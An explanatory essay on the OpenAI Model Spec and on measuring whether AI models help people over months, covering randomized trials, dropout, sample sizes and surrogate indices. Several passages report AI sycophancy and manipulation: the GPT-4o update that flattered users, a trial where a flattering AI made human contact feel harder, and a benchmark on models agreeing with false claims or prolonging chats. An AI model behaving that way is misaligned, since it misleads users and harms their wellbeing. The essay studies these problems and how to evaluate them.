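OpenAI revised its guidelines, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values as the document's basis. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), these include human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care, which includes attention to people's circumstances. A new passage explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what someone wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice.

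Training may not produce the behaviour a company's guidelines describe. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes an earlier version, which said ChatGPT should act like "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". *SpecEval* (2025) cites the update as an example of the gap between published rules and actual behaviour.

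Both companies acknowledge such gaps. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* web page says that Claude may not always live up to the document, even though Anthropic uses it in training. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that the company is exploring new training methods. OpenAI also measures how well its models follow the document, using a set of tests that Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* in March, before the latest revision.

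## Measuring whether an assistant helps over months

Good guidelines and careful training don't guarantee that an assistant will help users lose weight, learn mathematics or save more. To find out whether it does, an evaluator has to follow people for weeks or months and compare those who used the assistant with similar people who used a different one or none. The difference between the groups at the end is the assistant's long-horizon helpfulness. Without a comparison group, the evaluator would credit the assistant with changes that would have happened anyway, such as regression to the mean after a bad week.

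### An evaluation in five steps

1. **Name the goal and its measure.** The measure should come from outside the conversation. For a diet assistant, an evaluator can compare a week of daily weighings at the start with a week at the end. For a tutor, students can take a test without AI some weeks after they practise.

2. **Choose a horizon longer than the delay of the process.** A small, lasting change of diet takes about a year to produce half its effect, and a two-week trial would mostly measure water. Six months is much better, though still early. It also helps to measure again after people stop using the assistant. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which compared the chatbot Replika with word games, included a follow-up survey four weeks after the end.

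3. **Choose the comparison.** A group without an assistant shows whether the assistant helps at all. A group that chats casually shows whether its advice adds anything to the effect of a conversation. A group that uses the same assistant with another memory or feedback rule shows whether the rule matters. One trial can combine several comparisons. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires only. By contrast, a four-week experiment by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) with 981 people varied whether they typed or talked to a chatbot and what they talked about. That design can show which kind of use is better, but not whether any of them is better than no chatbot.

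4. **Assign people at random and fix the analysis beforehand.** The plan should name the main outcome, the date of measurement, the calculation and the treatment of missing answers. Otherwise, an evaluator can look at many outcomes and report the one that came out well. If an assistant has no effect on 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance.

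5. **Follow up everyone, including people who stop.** Suppose 60 of 100 dieters lose nothing and abandon the assistant, while the other 40 lose 5 kg each. The remaining users have lost 5 kg on average, but the whole group has lost only 2 kg. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. The researchers kept the 108 who no longer used chatbots in the analysis, with their use set to zero, and applied a statistical correction for the people who never replied. A correction helps, but with 63% of the participants missing, the results depend heavily on it.

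### A trial of personal advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested whether a conversation with GPT-4o about a personal problem improves wellbeing. In July 2025 they recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about it, and then talked with the model for 20 minutes.

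The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight groups discussed the chosen topic, one for each combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the model was told to give specific or general advice, and whether it received the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group talked about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned for a second survey two to three weeks later, with no sign that dropout differed between groups.

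In the second survey, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the model's advice. The model also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. Even when the recommendations were high-stakes, people followed more than 60% of them.

Following the advice brought no measurable benefit over talking about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and wellbeing into one score, where a difference of 1 is roughly one standard deviation. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the second survey they scored 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. The researchers did not formally calculate the sample size they needed, but the narrow range means the trial is unlikely to have missed a large effect.

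Personalization made a small difference. When the model had the participant's details, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%, and wellbeing at the second survey was 0.05 higher. Even so, people with personalized advice were no better off than the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues think the personal details probably offset the dip in wellbeing from discussing a problem. The details came from a single questionnaire session, so the result is only weak evidence about a memory that holds months of readings.

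People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more on the wellbeing score than those who didn't, but this doesn't prove that the advice works. In the hobby group, which served as the comparison, people who followed suggestions also improved more than those who didn't, by 0.17. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better. Without a comparison group, a company could mistake the difference among its own users for proof that its advice works.

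The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little or neither did. It also measured general wellbeing, not whether people solved the problem they had raised. Someone who asked how to change careers could hardly have changed careers within three weeks. One conversation is also a weak test of an assistant that people consult for months.

### Trials that last several weeks

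In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, by changing one number that adjusts the model's internal activity. They also varied whether the model had access to the person's earlier chats.

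After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A developer who chose a version by first impressions would have overestimated how much people would like the warm ones later. Using the warm versions for four weeks did not change emotional or social health compared with using the cold ones, and access to earlier chats did not affect either.

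In a large French trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the other group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood. The researchers had written down their planned analysis in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* on 3 January 2026, which makes it less likely that they picked results selectively. People who choose to talk to an AI every day may react differently from participants who were asked to.

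In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 306 ChatGPT users for two weeks and for 319 others for one day. The two-week break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day break, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the trial. The two-week group also met more people in person, although most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Their mood and general wellbeing didn't change.

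Dropout makes this result less certain. In the two-week group, 85.9% of participants completed the final survey of the intervention period, compared with 74.3% in the other group. Payment may explain the gap, since a completed break earned $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the other group. If the people who left the other group were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of the break. Zhao and colleagues adjusted statistically for missing answers, and a second method gave similar estimates. These methods work only if the recorded data explain who dropped out.

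In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave some of 486 US students access to Flourish, a wellbeing app whose chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. The others had to wait for access. After six weeks, the students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings, and their loneliness had fallen more. Depression, anxiety and stress did not clearly change. The waiting students had no substitute activity, so part of the benefit may come from attention or from expecting to feel better. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it.

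Whether a chatbot seems to help also depends on what it is compared with. In a two-week trial with first-year students, texting with a stranger eased loneliness more than talking to a chatbot, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The chatbot appeared to improve bad moods, and the researchers warn against concluding that chatbots make people lonelier.

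*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closest to testing how an assistant's manner affects people over time. The researchers assigned 1,400 US adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. People in the AI groups discussed personal problems in 12 sessions over three weeks, and the flattering AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. Comparing the three AI groups isolates the effect of the assistant's manner. The comparison with the no-AI group is harder to interpret because that group only completed two surveys and had no regular occasion to think about their problems.

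None of these trials lasted longer than six weeks, although some tutoring trials have run for up to two years. Longer studies of chatbots and wellbeing have mostly observed people without assigning them to groups. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes one in which more social use of chatbots predicted more emotional isolation four months later, but isolation also predicted more use. Without random assignment, it is hard to tell how much of the link comes from chatbot use increasing isolation and how much from isolation increasing use.

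### What conversations alone can show

Testing replies is much faster than following users for months. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a code of conduct for AI in social conversations, written with help from psychologists and online-safety specialists. Among other things, a model shouldn't flatter users, agree with false claims, pretend to have a human life, or use tricks to prolong a conversation. The paper's benchmark contains 969 opening messages, written by real ChatGPT users or adapted from their messages, and 3,147 checks of whether a reply breaks a particular rule. Another language model judges the replies.

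Huang and colleagues tested 26 models. Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, broke the rule in 13.8% of the checks, compared with 67.3% for Grok 3 about 19 months earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 does better than Grok 4.7 on general benchmarks but broke more rules, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily break fewer. Extended reasoning before the reply didn't reduce violations. The researchers also tested 229 conversations of two to five turns, in which violations were more frequent.

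Such a benchmark can show how different models respond to the same messages and whether an update has made a model more flattering. OpenAI could have used it to detect the problem with the GPT-4o update. It can't show how often a typical user encounters the behaviour, because every test message had already drawn a bad reply from at least one of three older models.

Checking an assistant against the code also cannot show what happens to people afterwards, and Huang and colleagues explicitly leave long-term interaction out of scope. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions of the chatbot broke the code by simulating emotions and claiming to have lived experiences. After four weeks, people were more attached to these versions, but their emotional and social health was no worse than with the cold ones. An assistant could also obey every rule in the code and still replace a diet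 that is working each time the user's weight reads high, because none of the checks involves a series of readings.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial that is too small may miss a useful effect. For two equal groups, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups' averages, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). To detect a difference of 0.15, a trial needs 15.7/0.0225, or about 700 people per group. If weight loss varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 kg, a difference of 0.15 is 0.75 kg.

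A measurement at the start can nearly halve the number of people needed per group. If that measurement has a correlation of *r* with the final outcome, the analysis can remove the variation it predicts, which multiplies the required number by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, this factor is 0.51, so about 355 people per group are enough.

| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People per group | With a baseline correlation of 0.7 |
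|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 800 |
| 0.15 | 700 | 355 |
| 0.20 | 390 | 200 |
| 0.30 | 175 | 90 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 50 |

These sample sizes count only people who finish the trial. If 20% drop out, the trial with a difference of 0.15 has to recruit 875 people per group, or about 445 if the analysis adjusts for the baseline. The 5 kg in the example describes how much weight loss varies, so it already takes starting weight into account, and an evaluator who uses it must not reduce the sample size again for the baseline.

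Small effects and small trials are both common in this field. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten trials of therapy chatbots and found an average reduction in depression of 0.40 standard deviations. The trials had about 130 participants each, enough to detect only differences of about 0.5 or more. For anxiety, the combined effect was close to zero. Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect a difference of 0.3 and found one of 0.10. Repeated surveys made their estimate more precise than a single comparison would have, but when a trial detects an effect much smaller than its planned target, the estimate is often too large. A general assistant's effect on someone's weight or savings could easily be as small.

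### Cheaper substitutes and how they fail

**Simulated users** let researchers test years of advice in an afternoon, as in the life-cycle simulation of financial advice. They are useful for finding gross errors before anyone gets hurt. But if simulated users always follow a diet, the simulation can't reveal that real people will give it up. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that using language models in place of people to predict long-term results requires two assumptions, that the simulated short-term behaviour matches what people would do and that this behaviour predicts the long-term result. An error in either assumption can reverse the conclusion.

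**Ratings in hindsight** work well when people can see whether the advice was right, as with the television in the simulated shop. Someone who has lost 3 kg can't see what she would have lost with other advice. In the advice trial, people who had followed a suggestion rated its effect on them about one point higher out of five than those who hadn't, and the difference was the same whether the conversation had been about a problem or a hobby. The advice groups and the hobby group gave similar ratings overall. This was consistent with the wellbeing scores, but the researchers could see that only because they had the hobby group for comparison. On their own, the high ratings from people who had followed a suggestion would have suggested a benefit.

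Technology companies often use early measurements to predict later outcomes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. These platforms typically test a change for three days to three months. To estimate later effects, a company can build a surrogate index, a formula that predicts a late outcome from early measurements. The company fits the formula to records of earlier users, runs a short trial, calculates each participant's predicted outcome, and compares the groups' average predictions.

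The main assumption is that the assistant affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) states this as a condition on the data: among people with the same index, the late outcome must not depend on which version they received. Early and late results must also be related in the same way in the old records and the new trial.

A diet can easily violate both conditions. Suppose that in past records, each extra kilogram lost in the first two weeks was associated with an extra 2 kg lost by six months. A new assistant recommends low-carbohydrate diets, and its users lose an extra kilogram of water in two weeks. The index predicts that they will lose an extra 2 kg by six months, although they may have lost no extra fat. Adding other early measures, such as waist size or whether people still follow the plan, would make the index less misleading.

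The experts at the workshop considered such reversals rare. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. One exception was at Facebook. When it sent people only the more relevant notifications, the time they spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. These experiments also mainly measured how much people used a service, which may settle sooner than their weight or knowledge.

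Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, but even a few can show whether an index is reliable. A developer could run one six-month trial of a diet assistant, check how well the early measures predicted the result, and then use those measures to screen similar changes to the assistant. A change that affects weight in a new way would need another long trial.

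### A trial that isolates recency bias

None of these trials varied how much an assistant relied on the latest reading. A developer could run such a trial with people who want to lose weight and own a smart scale. Everyone would weigh themselves daily and use the same model, with the same instructions, memory and schedule of messages. Ordinary code would calculate the weight estimate that the model uses, with a gain of 0.12 for one group and 0.50 for the other, like the overreacting model in the implied-gain example.

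In both groups, the assistant would also compare the estimate with the previous week's once a week and, if it had risen, replace one part of the plan with an equally safe alternative from a fixed list. This is too soon to change a plan in ordinary use, but it lets the gain affect what people do. The table shows the expected results with noise of 0.8 kg and random daily steps of 0.1 kg.

| | Gain 0.12 | Gain 0.50 |
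|---|---|---|
| Rise in the estimate after a reading 1.6 kg above it | 0.19 kg | 0.80 kg |
| Chance per week of changing a plan that takes off 0.5 kg a week | 3% | 24% |
| Unnecessary changes in 24 weeks | fewer than 1 | 5 to 6 |
| Days until the weekly comparison turns upward, on average, if a loss of 0.5 kg a week becomes an equal gain | 9 | 5 |

The last row is a reason to run the trial rather than assume its result. An assistant with a high gain raises more false alarms, but it also detects a real failure sooner, and some people may find frequent changes motivating.

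If a worried user types the raw reading into the chat, the model could react to it and spoil the comparison. Testers should therefore run the implied-gain test on both versions with realistic messages before the trial, and check during the trial that the estimates in the replies still differ as planned. Warnings about dangerous weight changes would use the raw readings in both groups.

The main outcome would be the change in average weight between the first and last weeks of a 24-week period, with another measurement after a year. The analysis would count everyone in their assigned group, including people who stopped using the assistant, whose scales could keep sending their weights. Detecting a difference of 1 kg would require about 400 people per group to finish, so the developer should recruit about 500 per group. A third group with only a scale would show whether either version helps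 at all.

If the group whose assistant has the higher gain changes plans more often and loses less weight, the extra emphasis on the latest reading is the cause, since nothing else about the assistant differed. If that group changes plans more often but loses just as much weight, the bias does little harm to dieters, at least over six months. If the two groups change plans equally often, the trial hasn't tested recency bias, regardless of how much weight each group loses.
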